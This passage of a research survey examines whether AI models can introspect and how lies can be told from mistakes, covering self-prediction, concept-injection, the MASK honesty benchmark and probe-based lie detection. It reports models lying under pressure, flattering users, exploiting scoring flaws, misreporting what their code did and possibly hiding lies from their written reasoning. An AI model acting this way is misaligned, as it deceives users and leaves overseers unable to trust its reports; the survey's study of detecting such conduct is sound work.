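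Training for consistency can also strengthen bad behaviour that is already consistent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested broader forms of consistency training on models deliberately given various faults. The training reduced some erratic failures, such as exploiting flaws in a scoring system, but made flattery of users worse. They recommend removing such faults before the training and testing for them again afterwards.

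## Does undoing or predicting its own output show that a model knows itself?

A model can undo its own output without knowing anything about itself, because it only has to understand the text. Suppose a model turns "canary" into "a small yellow songbird that people keep in cages" and later turns the description back into "canary". It succeeds because the description fits canaries, and it doesn't need to know who wrote the description or how the writer chose the words. Any other good reader would succeed too.

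A failed return leg is equally weak evidence about self-knowledge. The model may read poorly, or the inverse may be hard to compute, as when factoring the product of two large primes. People can also do things that they can't describe. Native speakers of English say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", yet few of them can state the rule for ordering adjectives, and a foreigner who learned it from a textbook may know it better. A retired pianist, on the other hand, may be able to explain exactly how to play a passage that she can no longer play herself.

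So a round trip could be evidence of self-knowledge only if writing the message gave the model useful knowledge that other readers lack. Researchers disagree about whether models have any such knowledge, partly because they disagree about what introspection is.

### What should count as introspection?

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a lenient definition of introspection. A model must describe one of its internal states accurately, and a causal process must link the state to the description. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model writes a sentence, considers how odd it is, and correctly infers whether its temperature is high or low. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, but they don't count a model's account of the process behind its own creative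 writing.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object with an example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She reads it and says she has a fever. She is right, and the fever caused the reading, but she hasn't introspected, because anybody in the room could have read the thermometer. They therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

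Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, sets four conditions for a model's description of its own state:

- The description is accurate.
- It depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training fails here.
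- The dependence runs through the network's internal activity, and not through words that the model has already written.
- The description comes from an internal representation of the state as a state. If researchers stimulate a network until it tends to say "love", and it answers "I am thinking about love", it may only have finished a stock phrase with the likeliest word.

The third condition rules out both the temperature example and an ordinary return leg, in which the model has only the written message to work from.

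Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, give the most weight to something like the fourth condition. They argue that privileged access is necessary but not enough, because a network uses its internal states for everything it does. A model that calls a film review positive is using its own activations, but nobody thinks it is introspecting. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow unusually large. The rule could be very reliable without representing the system's states as its own. They accept that some philosophers hold a looser view, in which people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use on other people's.

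Li's *Introspective Interpretability* (dated 2024, though it discusses later work) adds that retraining a model's behaviour should change its description of itself, and that retraining the description should change the behaviour. The second effect would make models more predictable, but it seems a strange requirement for self-knowledge, because somebody who announces a resolution and then keeps it makes her description true without learning anything about herself.

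*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest definition of introspection. Under it, a model is introspective if it can accurately compute some property of its own policy, the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs. One kind, "inverse policy introspection", is working out which input produced a given output. Any successful return leg therefore counts as introspection, even if others could have done the same. Naphade and colleagues evidently see this problem, because they also compare each model with others on the same tasks.

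Privileged access is the most useful of these requirements for someone deciding whether to rely on a model's account of itself, because without it they could learn just as much by asking a different model. Whether the model represents its states as its own matters more for questions about minds. An auditor could use a reliable alarm even if it worked like Singh and colleagues' simple rule.

### Predicting one's own answers

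Researchers can test for privileged access by comparing a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of the same behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time.

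When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions of that behaviour changed accordingly. But models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and training them to predict their own behaviour didn't improve their performance on related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

Rehearsal could explain the advantage. Somebody who wants to know which word she would say on hearing "salt" can think of salt and notice what comes to mind. This gives her an edge over an observer, though she may have no idea why she thought of "pepper". A model could similarly run part of the computation that would produce its answer and read off the answer's second character. Singh and colleagues accept that such a simulation would give privileged access, but not that it would be introspection in their stronger sense.

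Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for the same advantage in 21 open models that had no special training for the task. They began with 1,048 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and kept the 294 on which the models disagreed enough to be informative. They measured a model's preference in each pair directly, as the difference between the probabilities it gave the two sentences, and also by asking it questions such as which sentence was better English.

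If model A has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match model B's. But A's answers should also match B's probabilities fairly well if A and B are alike, and no model is more like A than A itself. The researchers therefore had to separate the effect of being the same model from the effect of similarity. In simplified form, they fitted

$$r(\text{answers}_A,\ \text{probabilities}_B) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{similarity}(A,B) + \beta_2\,[A = B],$$

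where $r$ is a correlation and the last bracket is 1 when A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Privileged access would make $\beta_2$ positive. It didn't come out positive. Models matched their own probabilities slightly less well than the similarity trend implied. A second experiment, with four sets of 1,000 word-prediction questions, gave the same result.

A straight-line correction for similarity is questionable here, because a model compared with itself is always at the very end of the similarity scale. The most convincing comparison, which doesn't need this correction, is between models that differed only in the random seed their training started from. A model's answers did not match its own probabilities reliably better than they matched the other model's.

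Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the two studies conflict because Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task and didn't control for how similar the models were. GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because its predictions were biased towards the answers it would give itself. A fairer comparison would use a model closely related to Llama and trained on Llama's behaviour. This objection is serious, but it is unclear how much of the 17-point gap could be due to differences in similarity.

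The questions also differed in a way that favours Binder and colleagues, who asked models about their own replies. "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, so a model with perfect access to its own probabilities might still answer it using what it has learned about grammar, and would be right to. The result is therefore good evidence that models don't use their probabilities when they judge sentences, but weaker evidence that they can't.

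Song, Lederman and colleagues tested the temperature example in a similar way. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no more accurate about their own temperature than other models that read the same sentence and instructions, and no group did better than guessing.

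Temperature is a difficult test of privileged access, though, because the setting applies after the network has computed its probabilities. The network can detect it only through the words that come out. A model might still have a small advantage in judging how unlikely those words were under its own probabilities, but these models apparently did not use that advantage.

A model can also seem to know itself when it is only using information in the input. Singh and colleagues reexamined a test in which Llama models saw sentences with labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations, and had to predict the labels of new sentences. The models did well, but a simple classifier that saw only the initial word representations, before the network had processed them, did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues made the labels depend on an arbitrary feature of the activations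 with no connection to meaning, the models did little better than always giving the most common label, so in the original test they had probably been sorting sentences by meaning.

Naphade and colleagues found an advantage in models without special training. Their four tasks included predicting a particular word of the model's own reply and predicting the verdict it would reach on an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them ($p = 0.021$). Since each model serves as both predictor and target, differences in general skill should largely cancel. But the design doesn't control for how similar the predictor is to the target, and without sibling models it is hard to say how much of the advantage would remain if it did.

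### Detecting planted concepts

A more direct method is to change a model's internal state without changing its text, then ask whether it can detect the change. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations for a word such as "dust", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the network's activity during a conversation. Lindsey first told the model that researchers might inject thoughts this way, then asked whether it detected one. At the best injection strength and the best point in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word. Without an injection, Anthropic's released models made no false reports in 100 trials.

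Another of Lindsey's experiments tests more directly whether a model knows how it came to write something. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The model was evidently using a trace of its earlier activity, which doesn't appear in the conversation's text. If each leg of a round trip runs in a separate call, the return leg has no such trace to use.

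*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best point in the network, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of its usable responses, with no false reports in 30 control trials. But it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any one point, and 74.8% of the wrong concepts it named were "apple".

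The correct guesses may not involve introspection either. An injected concept makes a model more likely to say the word, so it can end up naming the concept without having recognized it. Three results support this reading:

- Wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones often came much later, once the injection had had longer to affect the wording.
- When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but at many points in the network the model mentioned the right concept far less often.
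- Putting the word into the conversation in advance improved naming more than detection.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. They compare this with the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's theory that people often make up the content of their reports about their own minds.

Even detection needs careful controls. At some settings, the injected Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it reported feeling as if it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It reported its own injections more often than either, so an effect remains, but the disturbance from the injection probably caused a good share of the "yes" answers.

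Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) reported evidence in *Latent Introspection* that a model can both detect and identify an injected concept. They injected one of nine concepts into an earlier part of a Qwen-32B model's context and examined the probabilities behind its later answer. These carried 0.61 bits of information about which concept was injected, or 1.05 bits after the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may just make the concept's word more probable, which would put information about the concept into the answer without the model recognizing anything. Their explanation fits the evidence at least as well, and the two explanations will be hard to distinguish as long as the correct answer is also the word that the injection makes more probable.

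Singh and colleagues doubt that models detect injections specifically. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but put a strange instruction in the prompt, such as that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had seemed to detect injections, often reported these trials as injections too. When Llama could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, it did about as well as chance. This undermines the claim that the models detected an intervention in their activations, but it does less to weaken the claim that they registered an unusual state, since a strange instruction may well cause one. Singh and colleagues also note that a real inner monitor might not be able to identify a state's source.

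### Information that a model doesn't report

Other researchers have found models that fail to report changes even though their activations contain the necessary information. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the internal activity of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers separated real alterations from sham ones with an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. However, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, detected the alterations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy in the two models where the test was most carefully calibrated. A model trained on such alterations got all 200 test trials right. One model without this training always gave the same answer but was less confident after a real alteration.

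Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tracked, through a model's training, the gap between the information it held and what it could report. They used OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers publish copies from every stage. The model read nine numbered sentences while the researchers disturbed its activations on one of them, and then had to say which one. Early in training, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

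The probe was trained on 288 labelled examples and the model on none, which partly explains the early gap. Still, the information was present in the network long before the model could report it. Some of it was there even before training, when a probe on the network's random starting weights was right 37.2% of the time. A disturbance this strong apparently leaves a trace that almost anything could detect. Rubin and colleagues reasonably conclude that a model may find the sentence without any broader understanding of how it works.

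These studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Ferrara's models were much smaller than Lederman and Mahowald's, and a model's tendency to always give the same answer can easily spoil a yes-or-no test. On such a test, Lindsey's base models, which hadn't yet had chat training, made correct reports no more often than false ones, while Rubin and colleagues' base model could pick the right sentence out of nine. Small changes in method also matter. The same OLMo model's score fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers made the disturbance a few layers deeper in the network. On this evidence, some models can report some changes to their internal states that a reader of the text couldn't know about, but researchers have to search for the conditions under which they can. A model that doesn't report a change may still have the information.

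### Letting two models read each other's messages

Testers can apply the same logic to round trips by having models A and B each write messages, then having both models read all the messages. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

| Originals recovered | Case 1: A reads | Case 1: B reads | Case 2: A reads | Case 2: B reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A's messages | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
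| From B's messages | 80% | 70% | 78% | 80% |

In both cases, A recovers ten points more than B from A's messages, which could look like self-knowledge. In case 1, A has the same ten-point lead on B's messages, so A is simply the better reader. In case 2, A is two points behind on B's messages, so general skill can't explain its lead on its own. If $s_{ij}$ is the success rate of reader $j$ on writer $i$'s messages, the corrected advantage is

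$$D = (s_{AA} - s_{AB}) - (s_{BA} - s_{BB}).$$

Each bracket compares two readers on the same messages, so the writers' skill cancels. Subtracting one bracket from the other removes the readers' general skill. $D$ is $10 - 10 = 0$ in case 1 and $10 - (-2) = 12$ in case 2. It is the sum of A's advantage over B on A's messages and B's advantage over A on B's messages, so the average advantage in case 2 is six points. Scores close to 100% need careful interpretation because the better reader can't score much higher than the other.

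The correction for similarity needs a third model. Let C be a model trained the same way as A but started from different random numbers, and suppose C also recovers 78% from B's messages, which makes it as good a reader as A. If C recovers 89% from A's messages, the training that A and C share explains nearly all of A's lead over B, and only one point is specific to A. If C recovers only 80%, A's ten-point lead remains after both corrections.

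Experiments that test whether models read their own output better than other models' output have given mixed results. The study of word problems described earlier found no general advantage for models reading their own work, but the study of compliance certificates found an advantage of about four points. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) reports that GPT and Claude models read a small set of each other's messages about as well as their own. None of the three studies corrected for similarity between models, as Song, Mahowald and Hu did.

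Naphade and colleagues' benchmark includes a round trip of this kind, modelled on a guessing game. A model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model has to guess the word. Models scored between 91% and 99%, which leaves almost no room for a model to show an advantage in interpreting its own clues. The overall comparison between models pools this game with the other three tasks. In a harder task, a model saw one of its own replies and had to identify which of several similar prompts had produced it. Scores ranged from 36% to 61%, so models often couldn't identify the prompt even from a reply they had written.

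Even an advantage that survived both corrections could come from habits of wording. Suppose that, through some accident of training, A tends to write "rather warm" for 24 degrees and "quite warm" for 27, while its sibling makes no such distinction. On the return leg, the same network reads "rather warm" and leans towards 24. It benefits from the habit without representing it as a habit or as its own. (When training has tuned the two legs to each other, the habit may amount to a private code.)

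The same effect appears in programs that are far simpler than language models and that nobody would credit with self-knowledge. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a party game in which one player gives a one-word clue and a partner has to work out which words on the table it refers to. Some players were programs that chose words using word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers representing meanings. These programs did much worse when their partner used a different set of vectors, because the two then measured closeness of meaning differently.

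A similar question arises when one model translates another's activations into words. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) found that models usually decoded their own activations better than an outside model did, especially for precise facts. The paper attributes this to more compatible representations. In *Rep2Text* (2025), an outside decoder from the same family recovered text from a small Llama model's activations about as well as the model itself did. The decoder's family mattered more than its size, which also suggests that compatibility matters.

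Testers can check for compatibility by training a new reader. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) does this for compressed text, using a small decoder that starts from random weights. If the new decoder also recovers more from one method's output than from another's, that output holds more information and doesn't just suit its original decoder. For round trips, a tester could adapt Binder and colleagues' design by training B on many of A's messages paired with their originals. If B then recovers the originals from A's new messages as well as A does, A's advantage came from regularities that an outsider can learn.

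If B never catches up, the advantage would come from A's network rather than from having written the message, since a separate call retains nothing from the forward leg. Anyone with access to A can give the message to another copy and get an equally good reconstruction with the same amount of compute, so the advantage isn't privileged access by Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition.

A round trip tests self-knowledge only if the tester asks the model about itself. For example, the tester could ask A, before the return leg, to predict which of its messages it will fail to decode. An outside model that had studied A's past successes and failures would make predictions about the same messages, with as much computing time as A but without running A. If A's predictions were more accurate than the outside model's and those of a sibling with the same record, that would be evidence of privileged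 access, even if A failed every one of those round trips.

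## Can consistency checks tell a lie from a mistake?

The same false sentence can be a lie or a mistake. Suppose an estate agent's chatbot tells a buyer that a flat has never flooded, although it flooded in 2019. The flood records show that the statement is false, and asking again shows whether the chatbot will repeat it. But the statement is a lie only if the chatbot believed the flat had flooded, so calling it a lie requires estimating what the chatbot believed.

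The tester can't base that estimate on the statement itself, because then every statement would count as honest. Basing it on the flood records would assume that the model knows whatever is true, so every mistake would count as a lie.

### Asking when nothing is at stake

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, estimate a model's belief by asking about the same fact when the model has no reason to lie. They define a lie as a statement $S$ that differs from the speaker's belief $B$, made so that somebody will accept it as true. Their 1,500 scenarios each concern a fact that they could check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

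1. The researchers give the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false. It might have to write a press statement or a grant proposal, for example, that would read better with the facts changed.
2. Separately, they ask about the fact three times in a neutral way. If the answers differ, they record that the model has no belief about it.
3. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two related questions, and the answers have to fit the first one.
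4. Another language model works out what each reply asserted, and a program compares the statement with the belief.

Some scenarios put the relevant facts in the model's private instructions, so the neutral questions are unnecessary. If a model avoids the issue under pressure, the researchers count that as evasion, even when the omission would mislead someone.

The table gives some of the results from early 2025, as percentages. The last column shows how often the model's beliefs were true.

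| Model | Lied | Stated its belief | Evaded or had no belief | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | 14.2 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5 | 20.8 | 25.7 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 21.8 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4 | 27.7 | 38.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 47.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 13.9 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

GPT-4o's beliefs were nearly as accurate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but it lied far more often. A test of accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also to lie more (a rank correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty).

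Ren and colleagues checked in two ways whether they were really counting lies. Their hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic result 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question that took it out of its role and let it admit to having lied. Its replies matched the benchmark in 83.6% of the clear cases, but a model that always confessed would already have scored about 67%, because about two thirds of those cases were lies. GPT-4o could also have recognized a false answer by rereading it, without any knowledge of why it had written it.

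The test is weakest on intent, which the researchers built into the scenarios but didn't measure. According to Scale Labs' public leaderboard page, *MASK*, 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories include an explicit request for the false position, and about half do in the disinformation category. A model that writes a false essay at the user's request hasn't deceived the user, though it may have helped deceive someone else.

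### Models with no stable answer

Llama 3.2 1B lied least of the six models in the table, probably because it had few stable beliefs to contradict. The usual honesty score is the share of scenarios in which a model doesn't lie. Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4%. Scale Labs warns that the score rises when a model's beliefs are unclear.

Among cases where a model either lied or stated its belief, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest 64% of the time, Llama 3.2 1B 51% and GPT-4o 33%. A model that answered yes-or-no questions at random under pressure would match its own belief half the time, so Llama's 51% is very weak evidence about its honesty.

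Still, requiring a stable answer sensibly guards against counting guesses as lies. A model that guessed yes or no at random would give the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time. It would then have to guess two related answers correctly, so it would pass as having a belief only about 6% of the time. A model biased toward yes would pass more often.

When Ren and colleagues left out the cases with no belief, the link between computing power and lying weakened. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a single lie as a failure. So there is good evidence that larger models weren't more honest, but only weak evidence that they were less honest.

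### Scores since 2025

Many newer models lie much less on this test. Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished scenarios, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 72% and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning at 95%, with a top score of about 96%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b but about 45% for Code World Model, an open model for programming. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's reports on its own models, lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

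The improvement hasn't been steady, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a lower honesty rate than for any Claude model released since Mythos Preview. The model was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when its instructions steered it that way. It identified the claims as false in its written reasoning but made them anyway, partly because it judged them to be "low-harm".

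That reasoning is evidence of a lie rather than a mistake, because in it the model calls a claim false just before asserting it. But testers can't count on finding such admissions. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 to be among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so a model like this might be able to lie without admitting it there.

A good MASK score may also be a poor predictor of honesty in longer tasks. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the scores of 12 models with their success as impostors in a social deduction game and found no significant relationship. GPT-5 scored high on honesty but was still about average as an impostor. With only 12 models, the study could easily have missed a real relationship, and bluffing in a game may not be a sign of dishonesty outside it.

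### Falsehoods that recur

An invented detail, such as the name of the flat's previous owner, may change from one conversation to the next, as SelfCheckGPT assumes. But if the agent has instructed the chatbot to say that the flat never flooded, that instruction is in every conversation, so the chatbot can tell every buyer the same thing. A false belief or habit learned in training can also recur across conversations.

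Repeating the question therefore tends to catch inventions, which are often honest errors, and to miss instructed lies. Take 100 false statements, of which 70 are inventions, 20 are learned misconceptions and 10 are instructed lies. Suppose repetition exposes 90% of the inventions and 5% of the others. Of the roughly 65 statements that it exposes, fewer than one is a lie. Among the 35 or so that survive, more than a quarter are lies:

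$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.10 \times 70 + 0.95 \times 20 + 0.95 \times 10} = \frac{9.5}{35.5} \approx 27\% .$$

With these numbers, a false statement that changes between conversations is much less likely to be a lie than one that stays the same.

Ren and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that capable models' lies recur. If a model lies in 44.5% of single runs, and lies at least once in ten runs in 63.0% of scenarios, then it lies about 71% of the time ($44.5/63.0$) in the scenarios where it lies at all. This assumes that the single run was typical of the ten.

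| Model | Lied in a single run | Lied at least once in ten | Approximate rate where it ever lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 71.2% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 67.4% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 63.0% | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 35.8% | 37% |

Llama 3.2 1B again looks different. Its "lies" appeared in some runs but not others, as they would if many were slips or guesses. Errors in the automatic scoring also raise the middle column, since one wrong label in ten runs is enough to add to it. The true rates of recurrence may therefore be somewhat higher.

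Lies don't always recur across runs, because a model can also improvise them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2 claiming that its solutions to some programming tasks used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. The differences were large enough to misrepresent what the code did. The model might have given other numbers in a new run, but a reader could have caught the discrepancy without one by comparing the claim with the code.

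A confident guess is harder to classify. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had confidently stated answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases. If such a model names an owner and says it is certain, the name may be an honest guess even though the model has misreported its own certainty. Asking the same question several times helps, because answers that vary are evidence against the claim of certainty.

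Removing the instruction distinguishes a lie by the chatbot from a mistake. Without it, a chatbot that has read the flood records will probably say that the flat flooded, while one that has misread them will still say it didn't. The MASK benchmark relies on the same contrast. But a model trained to give everybody a false answer will also give it when asked neutrally, so MASK will record the answer as an honestly stated false belief.

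One way around this is to test whether the model uses the fact when answering other questions. Ren and colleagues note that a model which believes Paris is the capital of France will also use that belief when asked for directions to the capital. A tester could ask the chatbot where in the flat to store a piano, or what an insurer would charge. If it denies the flood but its other answers consistently take the flood into account, the denial looks much less like a mistake, though a thorough liar would make those answers match the denial too.

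### Suspects and their stories

The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall interviewed truthful and lying witnesses several times about the same event, and found that the liars' accounts were about as consistent as the truthful ones. Police officers and courts, however, often treat a changing story as a sign of lying. Granhag and Strömwall explained their result with a theory they called "repeat versus reconstruct", in which liars prepare a story and try to repeat it, while truthful people rebuild the event from memory each time, so they forget some details and recall new ones.

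*The Inconsistent Suspect* (Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag, 2014) reviews this research and distinguishes consistency within one statement, between a person's successive statements, between different people's statements, and between a statement and the evidence. Consistency with the evidence is the most promising. In an experiment by Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006), police trainees questioned people who might have stolen a wallet. Trainees who had learned to hold back the evidence until the suspect had given an account judged about 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for those without this training.

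Unexpected questions can also help. Aldert Vrij and colleagues (2009) interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together, though some pairs had invented the lunch. The liars had prepared for the obvious questions, but not for questions about the layout of the restaurant. By comparing partners' answers to these unexpected questions, the researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of the liars and truth tellers.

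The finding that lies can be consistent seems to hold for models too, but for different reasons. A human liar has to remember her earlier answers, whereas a model can rebuild the lie from the instruction in a fresh conversation and has the full text of its earlier answers within the same one. A truthful model's answers vary because of random sampling or small changes in the question, not because its memory of a fact fades or revives between interviews.

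Testers also have more control over a model than an interviewer has over a suspect. They can ask the model the same question in ten separate conversations, so that no answer is influenced by the others. They can also remove its reason to lie and ask again, which an interviewer can't do with a suspect.

Checking statements against evidence does carry over, as peralice's comparison of Fable's claims with its code shows. Asking unexpected questions may too. A chatbot instructed by an agent to deny the flood probably hasn't been told how to explain why the electric sockets are a metre above the floor, so it might improvise an explanation that changes between conversations. But an honest chatbot that didn't know the reason might also improvise, so the tester would still have to find out what the chatbot believed.

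### Looking for beliefs inside the network

A model's activations may reveal its beliefs even when its answers can't be trusted to. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find beliefs in activations without labels for which statements were true. They used logical consistency instead, since a statement and its negation should have opposite truth values.

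Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a set of yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "yes" ($x^+$) and once with "no" ($x^-$). The model reads both versions, and a probe turns its activations into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

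The first term requires the two probabilities to add to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term penalizes the probe unless one probability is close to 0. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activation for the "yes" versions from each "yes" version's activation, and did the same for "no", to keep the probe from just detecting the last word.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They also remained accurate when a misleading prompt made a model answer wrongly, as a lie detector should. But swapping all the labels leaves a consistent set of answers just as consistent, so the loss doesn't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood, and someone still has to decide which label means "true".

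Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that the problem is much wider than this. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Define a probe by $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. Then the loss on every question is

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0 + 0 = 0 .$$

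The second term is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. For 100 questions there are $2^{100}$ such rules, or about $10^{30}$. All of them have zero loss, but at most one gives the model's actual beliefs.

The proof allows any probe, but Burns and colleagues used linear ones, which can find only what the network represents in a simple way. This excludes most of the $2^{100}$ rules. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they added one of two random words to each question, or included the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes often picked up the word or Alice's opinion instead of the answer. So in practice the method tends to find the most prominent feature, which may not be the model's knowledge.

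The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised a related objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Properties other than truth also behave consistently under negation, so a probe that tracked what most people believe, for instance, could satisfy the same conditions. They also found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on simple negations. They still think the usual arguments that language models have no beliefs are mistaken, and that a model might well track truth because doing so helps it predict text.

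The point about negation may be weaker for better models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on labelled statements, such as facts about cities and animals, then tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B but succeeded on all six for the larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that the models, not the probes, caused the earlier failures. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes had been detecting something the model had learned.

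They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard. Their probes also learned from labels, so the results don't support the idea of finding beliefs through consistency alone.

Other work from 2025 reports mixed results. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes that separated deceptive from honest replies by Llama 3.3 70B, but judged this insufficient as a robust defence. *Liars' Bench*, a collection of several kinds of lies by open models, found that existing detectors consistently missed some kinds, especially where the conversation alone didn't reveal the lie, which is where a tester would most want to examine the model's internals.

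### Reporting what a person would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem with using labels. It imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. People train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions, by rewarding answers they judge correct. They hope it will learn to report what the system knows, but it might instead learn to work out and report what a person watching the cameras would believe.

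The two reporters agree as long as the cameras show what is happening. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the first reporter reports that the diamond is gone and the second reports that it is safe. The second can still be fully consistent. It answers no when asked whether the diamond is missing and whether anyone has broken in, because the imagined viewer has coherent beliefs about an undisturbed vault. Its answers would also satisfy both terms of Burns and colleagues' loss.

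Training on labels can even favour the second reporter. If the labellers are sometimes fooled, a reporter that predicts their beliefs will match the labels better than one that reports the truth. Bao's facts about cities and animals can't distinguish the two, since people know those answers. Burns has argued that a network probably contains only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could find them all and then work out which is which. That may be right, but working out which is which needs evidence from outside the consistency conditions.

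### Adding and removing a reason to mislead

Round trips can provide more evidence about honesty if a tester runs the same one with and without giving the model a reason to mislead. Suppose a model turns tables of sales figures into prose, and a reference decoder turns the prose back into tables. In one condition, the tester tells the model that the reader will pay a bonus if sales look high. In the other, the model has no stake in the figures.

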